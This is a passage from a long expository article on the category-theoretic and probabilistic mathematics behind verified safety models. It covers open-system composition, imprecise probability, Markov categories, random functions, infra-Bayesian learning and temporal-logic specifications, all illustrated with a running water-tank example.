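Interfaces therefore need two kinds of arrow between them. A wiring leads from the interfaces of the parts to the interface of the whole, while an interface map translates what happens at one interface into what happens at another. The two should be kept separate because a wiring builds a new system, while an interface map only compares existing ones. A double category has objects, two kinds of arrow called "loose" and "tight", and squares with loose arrows on one pair of opposite sides and tight arrows on the other. In DOTS the objects are interfaces, the loose arrows are wirings and the tight arrows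 are interface maps. As Corfield puts it, the loose direction concerns composition and the tight direction concerns behaviour.

Corfield's simplest example has sets as objects, relations as loose arrows and functions as tight arrows. Suppose that R relates tank x to tank y when x drains into y, and that S relates two districts when water can flow from one to the other. The functions f and g send each tank to its district. There is a square between R and S exactly when, for all x and y:

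R(x, y) implies S(f(x), g(y))

The plan of the districts must include every connection between the tanks. A square records that some connections and translations are compatible.

Libkind and Myers call their main structure a module of systems. It consists of:

- a double category of interfaces, wirings and the maps between them;
- a category of systems and the maps between them;
- a functor that assigns each system its interface;
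- an action, which is a rule for applying a wiring to a system to get another system.

An engineer must also be able to put systems side by side without connecting them. The word "module" comes from algebra, where numbers act on vectors by stretching them. Here, wirings act on systems. Applying two wirings in turn must give the same result as applying the combined wiring, apart from relabelling. Wiring tanks into stations and then stations into a network therefore gives the same network as wiring all the tanks at once.

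The definition also guarantees that if each part has a behaviour, represented as a map into that part, and a square shows that these behaviours agree at the wires, the maps combine into a single map into the whole. For example, if two tanks each have a possible history, and the histories agree about the levels at the pipe at every moment, the connected tanks can have both histories together.

The definition does not guarantee the converse, that every behaviour of the whole comes from behaviours of the parts in this way. The converse matters more for safety, because anyone who wants to prove that connected tanks never overflow must know that the histories of the parts account for everything the whole can do. Myers had studied the conditions for it in an unpublished book, and Libkind and Myers left the general theory to later papers.

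Checking the whole definition for each new field would be slow, so Libkind and Myers give general recipes, which they call doctrines, and prove that these always produce a module of systems.

One method of combining systems is to glue them together at their ports. For example, one Petri net can represent infection, in which one susceptible and one infected person become two infected people, and another can represent recovery, in which an infected person becomes a recovered one. Gluing the two nets at "infected" gives a standard epidemic model. Another method, which follows the control theorist Jan Willems, treats each system as a set of permitted behaviours. Joining two systems keeps the combinations of behaviours that agree on the variables the systems share.

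Libkind and Myers also have a method for connecting the outputs of some machines to the inputs of others. It covers differential equations as well as machines that move in steps. For example, a switch that flips whenever it receives a 1 can send its position, 0 or 1, to a second switch of the same type. If the first switch's input is always 1, the pair cycles through four combined positions, so connecting two machines that each count to two makes one that counts to four.

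### The debt to Baez

Baez and his collaborators join systems by means of cospans. A cospan is a pair of arrows that point at the same object. A structured cospan has the form:

L(i) → s ← L(j)

Here s might be a network of pipes, with i as its open left-hand ends and j as its open right-hand ends. L turns a bare list of ends into a network without any pipes, so all three objects have the same type. To connect two networks, a modeller glues the right-hand ends of one to the left-hand ends of the other. In a decorated cospan, the middle object is only a set of points, and a separate "decoration" supplies the pipes and their widths.

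Libkind and Myers show how to repackage structured cospans as a module of systems, so that earlier models of circuits, Petri nets and epidemics carry over. The two approaches differ mainly in how people design interfaces. With structured cospans, two systems connect in series only if the right side of one matches the left side of the other, which encourages modellers to design an interface with one particular connection in mind. Libkind and Myers give the example of a diagram by Baez and Jade Master, who later co-led one of the 22 projects. In the diagram, one place of a Petri net appears twice on the boundary so that it can connect to two places in another net.

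In DOTS, all of a system's ends belong to one interface, and a separate wiring determines which ends connect. The system stays the same however people later connect it, so an engineer could publish a model of a tank and others could use it unchanged in a waterworks she had never thought of.

Work on both approaches has continued. *Double Categories of Open Systems* (2025) develops the cospan approach. *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), which Myers co-wrote, traces DOTS back to his 2021 work on open dynamical systems. That work had a problem with strictness, which concerns whether equations hold exactly or only up to relabelling. For instance, gluing three networks in a different grouping may produce a copy that differs only in the names of its parts. Myers and Libkind solved the problem in DOTS, and the 2026 paper fits their solution into a more general theory.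 *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) also draws on DOTS and is about systems whose present state does not determine the next one.

### Two connected tanks

Consider an inlet tank and an outlet tank that stand side by side, with a pipe between them. Water enters the inlet tank at 2 units a minute and flows through the pipe at a rate equal to the difference in levels. It leaves the outlet tank at a rate equal to half that tank's level. If h₁ is the level in the inlet tank and h₂ the level in the outlet tank, their rates of change are:

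h₁′ = 2 − (h₁ − h₂)

h₂′ = (h₁ − h₂) − 0.5·h₂

A steady state is a pair of levels at which both rates are zero. We can find it from the parts by cutting the model at the pipe, which makes each tank an open system whose input is the level at the far end. If the inlet tank's input is b, then h₁′ = 2 − (h₁ − b), which is zero when h₁ = b + 2. If the outlet tank's input is a, then h₂′ = (a − h₂) − 0.5·h₂, which is zero when h₂ = 2a/3. Two teams could do these calculations without seeing each other's equations.

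Now join the pipe again. The inlet tank reads the outlet tank's level, so b = h₂, and the outlet tank reads the inlet tank's level, so a = h₁. This gives:

h₁ = h₂ + 2 and h₂ = 2h₁/3

The only solution is h₁ = 6 and h₂ = 4. At these levels, 2 units a minute enter, pass through the pipe and leave, and both tanks are well below the overflow level of 10.

*The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic* (Spivak, 2015) proves that the method finds every steady state, and no false ones, for any wiring of this type. David Spivak, who co-founded the Topos Institute and later joined Myers's team, describes each open system by a matrix with a row for every input and a column for every output. Each entry is the number of steady states with that input and output. He multiplies the matrices to connect systems in series and adds up diagonal entries to close a loop.

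For the inlet tank, the entry is 1 where the output equals b + 2 and 0 elsewhere. For the outlet tank, it is 1 where the output equals 2a/3. The product of the two matrices has a 1 wherever the outlet tank's output equals 2(b + 2)/3, where b is the inlet tank's reading. Closing the loop requires the output to equal the reading, which happens only at b = 4. The diagonal of the product therefore adds up to 1, the number of steady states. So the converse that safety proofs need does hold for steady states.

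Anyone could have solved those two equations directly, so the example shows no gain in speed. Spivak argues that the theory can do more than describe systems, because the steady-state matrix can be much smaller than the system itself. He considers a network of six neurons with three states each and four input wires that each carry one of two signals. A complete table of the network's behaviour has 2⁴ × 3⁶ rows, or about 11,700, while the matrix has 16 rows and 16 columns. Adding another neuron triples the table, but the matrix stays the same size as long as the network's outside wires don't change.

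That saving applies to only one question about the network. A different question needs another summary that composes, and a small one may not exist. Ammann acknowledges a related limit. The planned language can already describe a neural network as a continuous function, but she also wants it to expose the arrays of numbers inside, so that algorithms for storage and inference can use them. A general language will therefore need special-purpose algorithms for the systems that people most want to verify.

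### What does not compose so simply

A steady state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. In Spivak's example, a system's state x changes at the rate x′ = 2x − 3b + a, where a and b are inputs. With fixed inputs, any disturbance grows. But if the output x feeds back into the system as b, the equation becomes x′ = −x + a, and every disturbance dies away.

Stable systems can also become unstable when connected. Suppose that two systems obey x′ = −x + 2y and y′ = −y + 2x. Each settles down if the other is held constant, but together they can grow without limit. If both start at 1, both rise, and the higher they get, the faster they rise. So knowing whether each part is stable is not enough to tell whether the whole system is.

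To fix this, Spivak keeps more information about each steady state: how the rate of change depends on the input and on the state, and how the output depends on the state. He proves that this information composes. For the two tanks, it shows that the steady state is stable but that the tanks return to it slowly. Either tank would undo 63 per cent of a disturbance within a minute if its neighbour's level stayed fixed, but when both levels can change, this can take more than four and a half minutes. In April 2026 Capucci and Myers published a paper on composing proofs of stability.

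A stable steady state doesn't rule out an overflow either. If both tanks start at 9.8, no water flows through the pipe at first, and the inlet tank passes level 10 within ten seconds, even though the levels would eventually settle at 6 and 4 according to the equations.

Reachability, meaning which states a system can get to from a given start, composes badly. The inlet tank can reach a certain level if the outlet tank behaves in the right way, and the outlet tank can reach a certain level if the inlet tank does, but the two behaviours may not be possible at the same time. Knowing which levels each tank can reach separately therefore isn't enough to determine which pairs of levels they can reach together.

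Corfield answers that the mathematics can at least keep track of the failure. An ordinary functor preserves composition exactly, but with a lax functor, composing systems and then translating them may give a different result from translating them first and then composing the results. An arrow leads from one result to the other. The difference shows how far a property belongs to the whole system rather than to its parts, but someone still has to find out what the whole system can do. That is a serious limitation for the programme, because its safety requirements are often about reachability, as with the limit on overflows in the gatekeeper example.

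### Changing modes, general relations and coarse models

Three of the other projects in Dalrymple's list also concern the way models fit together.

Hadzihasanovic and his colleague Diana Kessler set out to develop Petri nets with several modes. In an ordinary Petri net, the places and the events that move tokens between them never change. A repair at the waterworks, for example, is an event that uses up a broken pump and a free crew and returns a working pump and a free crew. But during a flood, engineers might open a valve that turns two tanks into one, and the crew might put up barriers instead of repairing pumps. In the planned nets, a change of mode can alter the places, the events and how they interact.

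A modeller could imitate this with an ordinary net that contains every place and event any mode might need, with extra tokens to switch them on and off. Such a net would be hard to audit for a large waterworks. A net that changes mode is easier to read, but its definition must specify what happens to the tokens during the change. If two places become one, or a place disappears, a careless rule could make water or a repair crew vanish from the model.

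Nicola Gambino's project is about profunctors, which generalise relations. A relation between two sets gives a yes or no for each pair of elements, while a profunctor P between two categories gives a set P(c, d) for each pair of objects. One can think of this set as the ways c connects to d. Arrows in either category turn one connection into another. Composing P with a profunctor Q pairs every connection from c to some d with every connection from that d to e. Two pairs count as the same if they differ only by an arrow moved from one half to the other.

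Spivak's matrices are a simple example. In one version, each entry is the set of steady states instead of its size, and the matrix is a profunctor between categories that have only identity arrows. DOTS also depends on the idea, because the action of wirings on systems is a more elaborate relative of a profunctor. Better theorems about profunctors could therefore help several teams.

Gambino's own questions are more abstract. One is how to combine the operad counterparts of profunctors, which link one operad to another. Another is about the derivatives of analytic functors, which are the categorical counterparts of power series. In calculus, the derivative of xⁿ is n·xⁿ⁻¹. If xⁿ stands for a structure with n slots to fill, the derivative describes the n ways of leaving one slot empty. An engineer can picture a waterworks with one component missing, but getting from this theory to a safety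 proof would take several more steps.

Fernando Rosas's project is about when a coarse model can replace a fine one. He distinguishes "effective" from "leaky" abstractions. Suppose a waterworks has two identical pumps, and each working pump has the same small chance of breaking down on any day, independently of the other. A fine model that records which pumps are broken has four states, while a coarse model that records only how many are broken has three. The coarse model predicts the number of broken pumps just as well, because the chances of what happens next are the same whichever pump is broken. In general, a coarse model is exact if the fine states in each group have the same chances of moving to each of the other groups. In DOTS, such a simplification is a map from the fine system to the coarse one.

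The tank from the gatekeeper example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the pump stays on, and we group levels 0 to 4 as "low" and levels 5 to 9 as "high", with level 10 as an overflow. The chance of an overflow in the next minute is 1/3 at level 9 but zero at level 5, so knowing only that the level is "high" is not enough to predict what happens next.

A cautious modeller could assume the worst and use 1/3 for every high level. The coarse model would then never understate the risk, but it would overstate it too much to be useful. In the worst case, a tank starting from level 3, which counts as low, becomes high in the first minute with probability 1/3 and then overflows in the second with probability 1/3. That is already a risk of 1/9, and the specification allows only 1/100. In the fine model the risk is at most 1/128, so the checker would reject a controller that meets the specification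 because of how the water levels were grouped.

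## Representing chance and ignorance in one model

The coarse model of the tank gives only a range, from 0 to 1/3, for the chance that a "high" tank overflows in the next minute. Large world models will have many such imprecise probabilities. In his call for proposals, Dalrymple wrote that probability alone lacks "sufficient epistemological humility", and he asked for languages that describe whole classes of probabilistic models. A controller would count as safe only if the risk of harm stayed below the limit in every model in the class.

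Three kinds of uncertainty come up in the tank:

- Probability is a known chance. With the pump on, the level rises with probability 1/3.
- Nondeterminism means that anything in a range may happen, and the model gives no chances. In any minute an engineer may or may not open a drain valve, for reasons of her own.
- Knightian uncertainty, which takes its name from the economist Frank Knight, means that the chance itself is unknown. The maker of a new pump might promise only that the level will rise with a probability somewhere between 1/4 and 1/3.

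Mathematically, nondeterminism is an extreme case of Knightian uncertainty. A modeller can treat the engineer's decision as the toss of a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1.

### Sets of distributions

The economist Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on green, and would also rather bet on red than on blue. No single probability distribution can justify both preferences, because green and blue would each need a probability below 1/3 and they share 2/3 between them. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, use the urn to introduce credal sets. A credal set K is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one. "Convex" means that if p and q are in K, then so is every mixture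 r·p + (1 − r)·q with r between 0 and 1. An event A then has two probabilities:

lower probability of A = the smallest p(A) for p in K

upper probability of A = the largest p(A) for p in K

The lower and upper probabilities of red are both 1/3. For green, the lower probability is 0 and the upper is 2/3. These are easy to find when K has finitely many corners because K is convex, so the smallest and largest values always occur at a corner.

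If the tank's new pump stays on, the risk of an overflow from level 3 is about 0.04 per cent when the level rises with probability 1/4, and about 0.7 per cent when it rises with probability 1/3. The specification allows an upper probability of 1 per cent, so the controller passes. If the maker could promise only that the level rises with probability at most 2/5, the upper probability of an overflow would be about 4.2 per cent and the controller would fail, even though the pump might be as good as the old one. A modeller who knows less about the pump therefore has to reject more controllers.

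Dalrymple's call described credal sets as an "elegant baseline combination" of probability and nondeterminism. They work well for a single uncertain step, but problems arise when a model has several steps.

### Why the order of choices matters

A fair coin lands on x, either heads or tails, and an adversary picks y, also heads or tails. How likely is it that x = y?

If the adversary picks first, the chance of a match is exactly 1/2. This holds even if she picks heads with some probability q, since ½·q + ½·(1 − q) = 1/2. If she picks after seeing the coin, she can always match it or never match it, so the chance may be anything from 0 to 1. The same difference arises at the waterworks, where a farmer who draws from the tank may decide in the morning how much to take or wait to see whether it rains.

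String diagrams ought to show the difference. In the first game the coin and the adversary are two boxes on separate wires, and in the second a wire carries x to the adversary. Boxes on separate wires can slide past each other, so the first diagram must mean the same whichever box comes first. Ordinary credal sets don't meet this requirement, because when the adversary's step comes after the coin's, the standard rule for combining credal sets lets her choice depend on the coin even without a wire.

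Computer scientists had run into a related problem decades earlier. They usually describe effects such as chance with a monad, which turns a set of outcomes into a set of uncertain outcomes and has a rule for flattening two layers of uncertainty into one. The monad for probability flattens a lottery whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries into a single lottery by multiplying the chances. The monad for nondeterminism flattens a choice among sets of options into one larger set.

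Combining the two monads into sets of distributions requires a swap that turns a distribution over sets into a set of distributions. If the swap is compatible with the rules of both monads, it is a distributive law, and the combination is itself a monad. *From Multisets over Distributions to Distributions over Multisets* (Jacobs, 2021) recounts that Gordon Plotkin noticed around 2000 that no such law exists.

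*Don't Try This at Home* (2018) presents Plotkin's argument, which needs only four outcomes a, b, c and d. Someone tosses a fair coin, then picks from {a, b} on heads or from {c, d} on tails. A distributive law would turn this procedure into a set S of distributions.

1. Relabel c as a and d as b. The coin no longer matters, since the choice is now between a and b either way, so the law must give "certainly a" and "certainly b" and nothing else. Every distribution in S must therefore have put all its weight on a and c, or all of it on b and d.
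2. Relabel c as b and d as a instead. By the same reasoning, every distribution in S put all its weight on a and d, or all of it on b and c. Together with the first step, this means that each one put all its weight on a single outcome.
3. Now relabel b as a and d as c. Nobody has a choice any more, so the law must give half a and half c. But no relabelling can turn a distribution with all its weight on one outcome into half and half.

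Mathematicians have found several ways round this. Jacobs shows that a distributive law exists if the nondeterministic part is a multiset, which records how many times each option occurs, instead of a set. Another solution is to require convex sets. According to *noDice* (2026), a naive combination can give (c₁; c₂); c₃ a different meaning from c₁; (c₂; c₃), where the semicolon means "then", and convexity removes the discrepancy. A third is to drop some of the requirements and use a "weak" distributive law. *Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic* (2024) confirms that one exists on compact Hausdorff spaces, a class of well-behaved spaces. *Monotone weak distributive laws over the lifted powerset monad in categories* (2025) works out when such laws exist in a wider range of settings and shows that many of these settings have none.

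Convex sets make the *grouping* of steps irrelevant, but this doesn't settle the coin game, which depends on their *order*. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024) point out in *Compositional imprecise probability* that even a true distributive law can produce a combination in which the order of independent steps matters. They thought distributive laws were not necessarily the best place to start for their purposes.

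### Naming what nobody knows

Liell-Cock and Staton, working in Staton's project at Oxford, instead listed the properties they wanted in a small programming language with fair coins and unknown choices. It should be possible to swap independent steps and to remove a step whose result is never used. The usual rule for "if" should also hold, so that a step that begins both branches can be moved in front of the "if", or from there back into both branches.

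Together, these harmless-looking demands make the two coin games equal. The program for the fair game picks y, tosses x, and compares them. The pick and the toss are independent, so we can swap them and toss x first. We can then split on the result of the toss and move the pick into the branches, so that the program picks y and compares in both the heads branch and the tails branch. The program now contains two picks, and nothing connects them. If they are separate picks, the adversary can choose heads in one branch and tails in the other, which means she is playing the second game.

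They solve this by naming every unknown choice. The two branches share one choice if both use the name a, but there are two separate choices if one uses a and the other uses b. The table lists the possible outcomes.

| Names in the program | Pick after heads | Pick after tails | P(x = y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a in both branches | heads | heads | 1/2 |
| | tails | tails | 1/2 |
| a after heads, b after tails | heads | heads | 1/2 |
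| | heads | tails | 1 |
| | tails | heads | 0 |
| | tails | tails | 1/2 |

Formally, a program with a set A of names and outcomes in X is a function

2^A → D(X)

where 2^A is the set of all ways of answering yes or no to the named choices, and D(X) is the set of distributions on X. Each list of answers gives one ordinary distribution, and all the mixtures of these distributions form the credal set. Mathematicians call the structure a graded monad, because each program carries a grade, here the names it uses. When two programs are combined in the ordinary way, their names must not overlap.

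Liell-Cock and Staton prove two main theorems. First, if R(f) is the credal-set version of a process f, then R(g∘f) is always contained in R(g)∘R(f), so composing the named processes before taking the credal set can only tighten the bounds. In the coin game with one name, this order gives exactly 1/2, while the older method gives everything from 0 to 1. Second, treating any more programs as equal would either merge programs with different credal sets or break the rules of composition.

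Tighter bounds help only if the names are right. A modeller who uses one name because she assumes the farmer decides in the morning will underestimate the risk if the farmer waits for the rain. Older methods make the cautious assumption automatically. With names, someone has to justify each claim that two unknowns are the same, and people have to audit that claim along with the rest of the world model.

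The 2024 theory also covers only a finite set of outcomes and has no loops, so it cannot yet model a tank that may run for any number of minutes. A program can draw from each unknown source only once, so it cannot estimate an unknown chance from a pump's record.

### From the theory to a program

The 2024 paper left open the question of how to calculate with such programs. The 2026 paper answers it for finite models, using a library of about 1,200 lines in the programming language Haskell. If a programmer joins two programs that both use the name "a", the compiler reports an error, so two unknowns cannot become linked by accident.

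The library turns each program into a binary decision diagram, a flow chart that tests one coin at a time and reuses repeated parts. The chances on a coin's two branches are fixed numbers if the coin is ordinary and depend on a variable if its chance is unknown. The probability of an event is then a polynomial in these variables with none of them squared, so it is linear in each one when the others are held fixed. Its minimum and maximum therefore occur when every variable is 0 or 1, and the library can find exact bounds by trying all the combinations.

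Sometimes the unknown doesn't affect the result. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host opens another door that he knows hides a goat. If both remaining doors hide goats, his preference between them is unknown. The library calculates that a contestant who switches to the other closed door wins with probability exactly 2/3, whatever the host's preference.

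With k unknowns there are 2^k combinations. An hour of the tank, with a fresh unknown chance each minute, has 60 unknowns and about a billion billion combinations. Liell-Cock and Staton argue that no method can avoid this growth in general, because finding exact bounds belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. They offer two faster methods. The first searches for the worst case by moving step by step in the direction that makes the result worse. It stayed accurate on urns with up to nine colours. The second works with ranges throughout. The range it gives always contains the true range but can be far too wide. In one example it gives an expected score between −5 and 5 when the score is exactly 0.

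The second kind of error is much better for a safety proof, because a search that stops too early understates the risk. A certificate can sometimes make the enumeration unnecessary. In the gatekeeper example, the eleven numbers are a certificate for every pump that keeps the chance of rising at or below 1/3.

Other researchers have taken up the named choices. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) uses them in a systems theory closely related to DOTS, so that parts of a larger system can contain unknowns. *Deriving Program Logics from Distributive Monoidal Categories* (2025) shows how to embed the graded theory in an ordinary category by adding one object for the named choices, so that logics for reasoning about programs can use it. *noDice*, by Tobias Gürtler and Benjamin Kaminski, instead leaves its unknown choices unnamed. Liell-Cock and Staton regard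 its algorithms as state of the art but note that independent steps in it can no longer be reordered.

### Calculating with drawings of chance

Staton's project belongs to categorical probability, which studies random processes through the ways they connect. Its usual setting is a Markov category, which Tobias Fritz proposed in 2020 as a foundation for probability. The arrows are processes that can run one after another or side by side. Every object has an arrow that copies a value and another that discards it. Running a process and discarding its result must be the same as discarding its input, because the chances of all the results add up to 1. In the standard example, the objects are finite sets and the arrows are tables of probabilities, like those for the float switch and the relay.

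The copying arrow distinguishes random processes from deterministic ones. Two copies of a single fair coin toss always agree, while two separate tosses agree half the time. A process is deterministic exactly when running it once and copying the result is the same as copying the input and running the process on each copy. Definitions like this let mathematicians prove theorems about independence or conditioning once for both finite tables and continuous distributions. *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (2025) describes Markov categories as standard in the field and shows how to update on evidence by redrawing a string diagram.

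Zanasi's project studies which redrawings are needed. Many drawings can represent the same table of probabilities. For example, a fair coin followed by a device that swaps heads and tails has the same table as a fair coin alone. A set of equations between drawings is *sound* if it never equates two drawings with different tables. It is *complete* if any two drawings with the same table can be turned into each other using only those equations. The rules of school algebra, for comparison, are enough to turn (x + 1)² into x² + 2x + 1, so nobody has to test the two expressions on every number. A checker could similarly confirm that two world models agree by following a list of redrawing steps, without writing out the tables, which for 30 yes-or-no wires would have about a billion rows.

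Sarkis and Zanasi (2025), in *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, bring together complete sets of equations for three kinds of process:

- random processes on bits, whose tables have sides of length 2, 4, 8 and so on;
- Gaussian processes, which apply a linear function and add noise that follows a bell curve;
- processes on bits that also contain unknown choices, a simplified version of Liell-Cock and Staton's theory.

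Other work had already settled the first two, though Sarkis and Zanasi give a new proof for the Gaussian case. The third is new. A drawing with *a* unknown bits represents a list of 2^*a* tables, one for each setting of the bits, and the bits appear as extra wires coming out of the bottom of a box. Sarkis and Zanasi prove a general theorem that, under certain conditions, combines complete equations for the processes with complete equations for the extra wires. With that theorem, they needed only one new symbol, for an unknown bit, and one new equation, which makes discarding an unknown bit the same as never producing it.

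They also use the extra wires to model interventions. Suppose that records from the waterworks show high water whenever the pump is running, because operators switch it on when the water is high. A controller that switches the pump on will still lower the level. World models for controllers need to cover both what people observe and what happens when someone intervenes. Sarkis and Zanasi draw a single diagram that gives either model, depending on what they attach to the extra wire.

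Completeness guarantees that a chain of redrawings exists, but not that the chain is short. Drawings on bits include ordinary logic circuits, and nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether two logic circuits agree. The equations for unknown choices compare whole lists of tables, so they can treat two models with the same credal set as different. The rules also prove that two things are equal, while most safety requirements are inequalities, such as a risk of at most 1/100. *Completeness for Probabilistic Boolean Tapes* (2026) continues the search for complete equations.

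Pawel Sobocinski's project in Tallinn is about the specifications themselves. According to Dalrymple's list of projects, he and Eigil Rischel set out to combine Markov categories with a graphical form of first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there exists". In that form a box stands for a relation instead of a random process, so a drawing might express "every tank has a drain that is open". The two kinds of diagram have different rules for discarding. In a Markov category, running a process and discarding its result is equivalent to not running it. When one end of a relation is discarded, it still matters whether anything was there, which is what "there exists" expresses. A language that combines the two has to keep track of where each rule applies.

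### Random functions

Ohad Kammar's project in Edinburgh addresses a difficulty that does not arise in any of the finite examples so far. A waterworks model often needs a random *function*, for instance when nobody knows a pump's flow at each pressure or tomorrow's demand at each moment.

Ordinary probability theory, which rests on measure theory, does not assign a probability to every set of numbers. For a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, some sets are so irregular that giving them any probability leads to a contradiction. Mathematicians therefore assign probabilities only to a collection of well-behaved sets, called events, that they build up from intervals. A function is measurable if, for every event among its outputs, the inputs that it sends into that event also form an event.

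Random functions need events too, which are now sets of functions. Applying a random function f to a random number h should at least give a random number f(h), which requires the operation that takes the pair (f, h) to f(h) to be measurable. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that no choice of events makes this operation measurable for the set of all measurable functions from the real line to itself. Modellers usually avoid the problem by picking a smaller family of functions, such as straight lines with a random slope. The designer of a general language can't do that so easily, because programmers often pass functions to other functions.

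Chris Heunen, Kammar, Staton and Hongseok Yang found a repair in *A convenient category for higher-order probability theory*, a paper of 2017. They don't begin by choosing events in a space X. They choose which functions from the real line to X count as "random elements", meaning acceptable ways of turning a random real number into a random point of X. The choice has to obey three rules:

1. Every constant function is a random element.
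2. If α is a random element and g is a measurable function from the real line to itself, then α∘g is a random element.
3. If someone cuts the real line into a list of events and uses a different random element on each piece, the result is a random element.

A set with such a choice is a quasi-Borel space, and a function between two of these spaces is allowed if it turns random elements into random elements. These definitions nearly determine what a random function from X to Y must be. It is a rule α that assigns an allowed function α(r) to each real number r, such that the map from the pair (r, x) to α(r)(x) is itself allowed. Applying α to a random input x(r) gives α(r)(x(r)), which is always a random element of Y. A simple example is a pump whose flow at pressure h is r·h, with r random.

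The main theorem is that the functions between any two quasi-Borel spaces form another quasi-Borel space, even when the inputs and outputs are themselves functions. The order of independent random draws still doesn't matter, and the theory agrees with ordinary probability on the real line and other familiar spaces. All randomness has to come from a random real number, but this is a limitation only for spaces that engineers are unlikely to meet.

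The theorem was seven years old when ARIA chose its teams, so the agency was paying for what Kammar could build on it. He planned a core language whose programs a computer could check and store in versions. Quasi-Borel spaces handle known chances, though, and imprecise probability was among the formalisms Kammar still had to connect. Liell-Cock and Staton suggested that quasi-Borel spaces might fit with their theory of imprecise probability, because both describe uncertainty through random elements. Combining them would extend the theory's named choices from finite sets to functions.

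### Learning when the world is only partly predictable

The projects above provide ways of writing down what people know and don't know. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the project at ALTER, wants guarantees for an agent that has to learn about the world for itself, and she and her colleagues call their approach infra-Bayesian. A Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each assigning a definite probability to every possible event, and it shifts its confidence among them as evidence comes in. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis instead gives a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges each action by the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

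Suppose that an agent chooses each day between two pumps. Pump A gets through the day without a fault with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and pump B with a probability between 0.5 and 1. If a good day is worth 1, the agent can guarantee itself 0.6 a day on average by choosing A. In general the guaranteed value v is the best, over all actions, of the worst expected reward, and the regret after N rounds is:

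regret = N·v − total reward

The agent doesn't know the ranges at the start and has to learn from experience. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best result it could have guaranteed had it known the true hypothesis, rather than the best result possible in hindsight. If it could have guaranteed 600 good days in 1,000 and collects 570, its regret is 30. A regret bound is a theorem that limits this shortfall. When the bound grows more slowly than the number of days, the average shortfall per day shrinks towards zero, however the world behaves within the ranges. Kosoy studied such bounds for repeated choices of this kind in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), and she and Alexander Appel continued the work in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025).

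Prediction raises a related problem, which Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, solves with sets of outcomes and no probabilities. Her example is a car. Physics and the car's design limit where it can be a moment from now, but within those limits it goes where the driver likes, and she doesn't want to assume anything about drivers. In each round the learner sees a situation x and names a set α of possible outcomes. Then the actual outcome y appears. If h(x) is the set of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, the prediction is correct when:

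y ∈ α ⊆ h(x)

The learner is overconfident if it ruled out an outcome that then happened, and underconfident if it allowed one that can't happen. It may never detect its underconfidence, because an outcome that hasn't happened yet might still be possible.

Kosoy proves that when the number of possible outcomes is finite, every class of hypotheses falls into one of three types, depending on how many mistakes the best learner makes over N rounds. It makes either a bounded number of mistakes however large N is, roughly √N mistakes (ignoring logarithmic factors), or, in the worst case, a mistake in every round. In the classical theory, where each situation has one right answer, only the first and last types exist.

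An example with a row of numbered valves shows where √N comes from. One valve is stuck open, but the learner doesn't know which, and the others may be open or shut at any inspection. Suppose the learner has found a valve open at every inspection so far. If it keeps predicting "open or shut" and this is the stuck valve, it makes an underconfidence mistake each time. If it switches to "open", the valve may be shut next time, which is an overconfidence mistake. An adversary can wait at each valve for the learner to switch, show it a shut valve and move on to the next. Over N inspections, the learner makes about √N mistakes, because it either keeps predicting "open or shut" for √N inspections of some valve, which may be the stuck one, or switches too soon at about √N different valves.

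To do as well as possible, Kosoy's algorithm keeps every hypothesis that the evidence has not ruled out. For each one, it counts the mistakes it would have made so far if that hypothesis were true, because it can't know how many it has actually made. For a finite class of hypotheses, the algorithm never makes more mistakes than the number of hypotheses minus one.

All these bounds assume that the true hypothesis is in the learner's class. Kosoy leaves open the case where it isn't, and reports that early attempts suggest the classical methods won't work there. She also leaves open the version in which hypotheses give sets of probability distributions, which would bring the theory closer to credal sets. Infinite sets of outcomes are another open problem, so anyone applying the theory to a tank with a continuous level would first have to round the level to whole units.

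In the gatekeeper plan, people audit one world model, and every proof depends on it. Kosoy assumes only that the truth lies somewhere in a large class, and leaves the agent to learn from there. Her theorems, however, are about the total number of mistakes over a long run, and they allow some. That is acceptable when a mistake is a poor forecast, but a controller that could flood the town with a single mistake needs a proof that holds from the first minute, while it is still learning.

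## Stating what counts as safe

To prove that a controller is safe from the first minute, someone must write down exactly what must not happen. The tank's requirement was still partly in English ("before it reaches 0"), but a checker can only use it if all of it is in symbols. Ammann expects specifications to combine claims in probabilistic temporal logic with questions about what would have happened otherwise. Her example is a limit on harm compared with doing nothing.

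### From a sentence to a formula

Ordinary logic has "and", "or", "not" and "if". Temporal logic adds operators about time. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any statements about the tank. Every example is true of a tank whose level is 2, 5, 8 and 7 in successive minutes.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | φ holds in every minute | G (level < 10) |
| F φ | φ holds in some minute | F (level = 8) |
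| X φ | φ holds in the next minute | X (level = 5) |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds in some minute, and φ holds in every minute before it | (level < 8) U (level = 8) |

A probabilistic temporal logic can also limit the chance that such a statement comes true. The tank's requirement becomes:

3 ⊨ P≤1/100 [ (level > 0) U (level = 10) ]

From left to right, the symbols mean:

- 3 is the starting level.
- ⊨ means that what follows holds for that start.
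- P≤1/100 [ … ] means that the statement in brackets comes true with probability at most 1/100.
- level > 0 means that the tank is not empty.
- U means "until".
- level = 10 means that the tank overflows.

Once requirements are formulas, engineers can calculate whether they conflict. A pump that runs dry may burn out, so engineers might add the requirement G (level ≤ 1 → pump off), where the arrow means "if … then". A controller that keeps the pump on at every other level meets both requirements, with an overflow risk of 0.97 per cent. If a more cautious engineer changes the 1 to a 2, each requirement still looks sensible alone, but the overflow risk is at least 2.7 per cent whatever the controller does at the other levels, so no controller can meet both.

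### Harm compared with doing nothing

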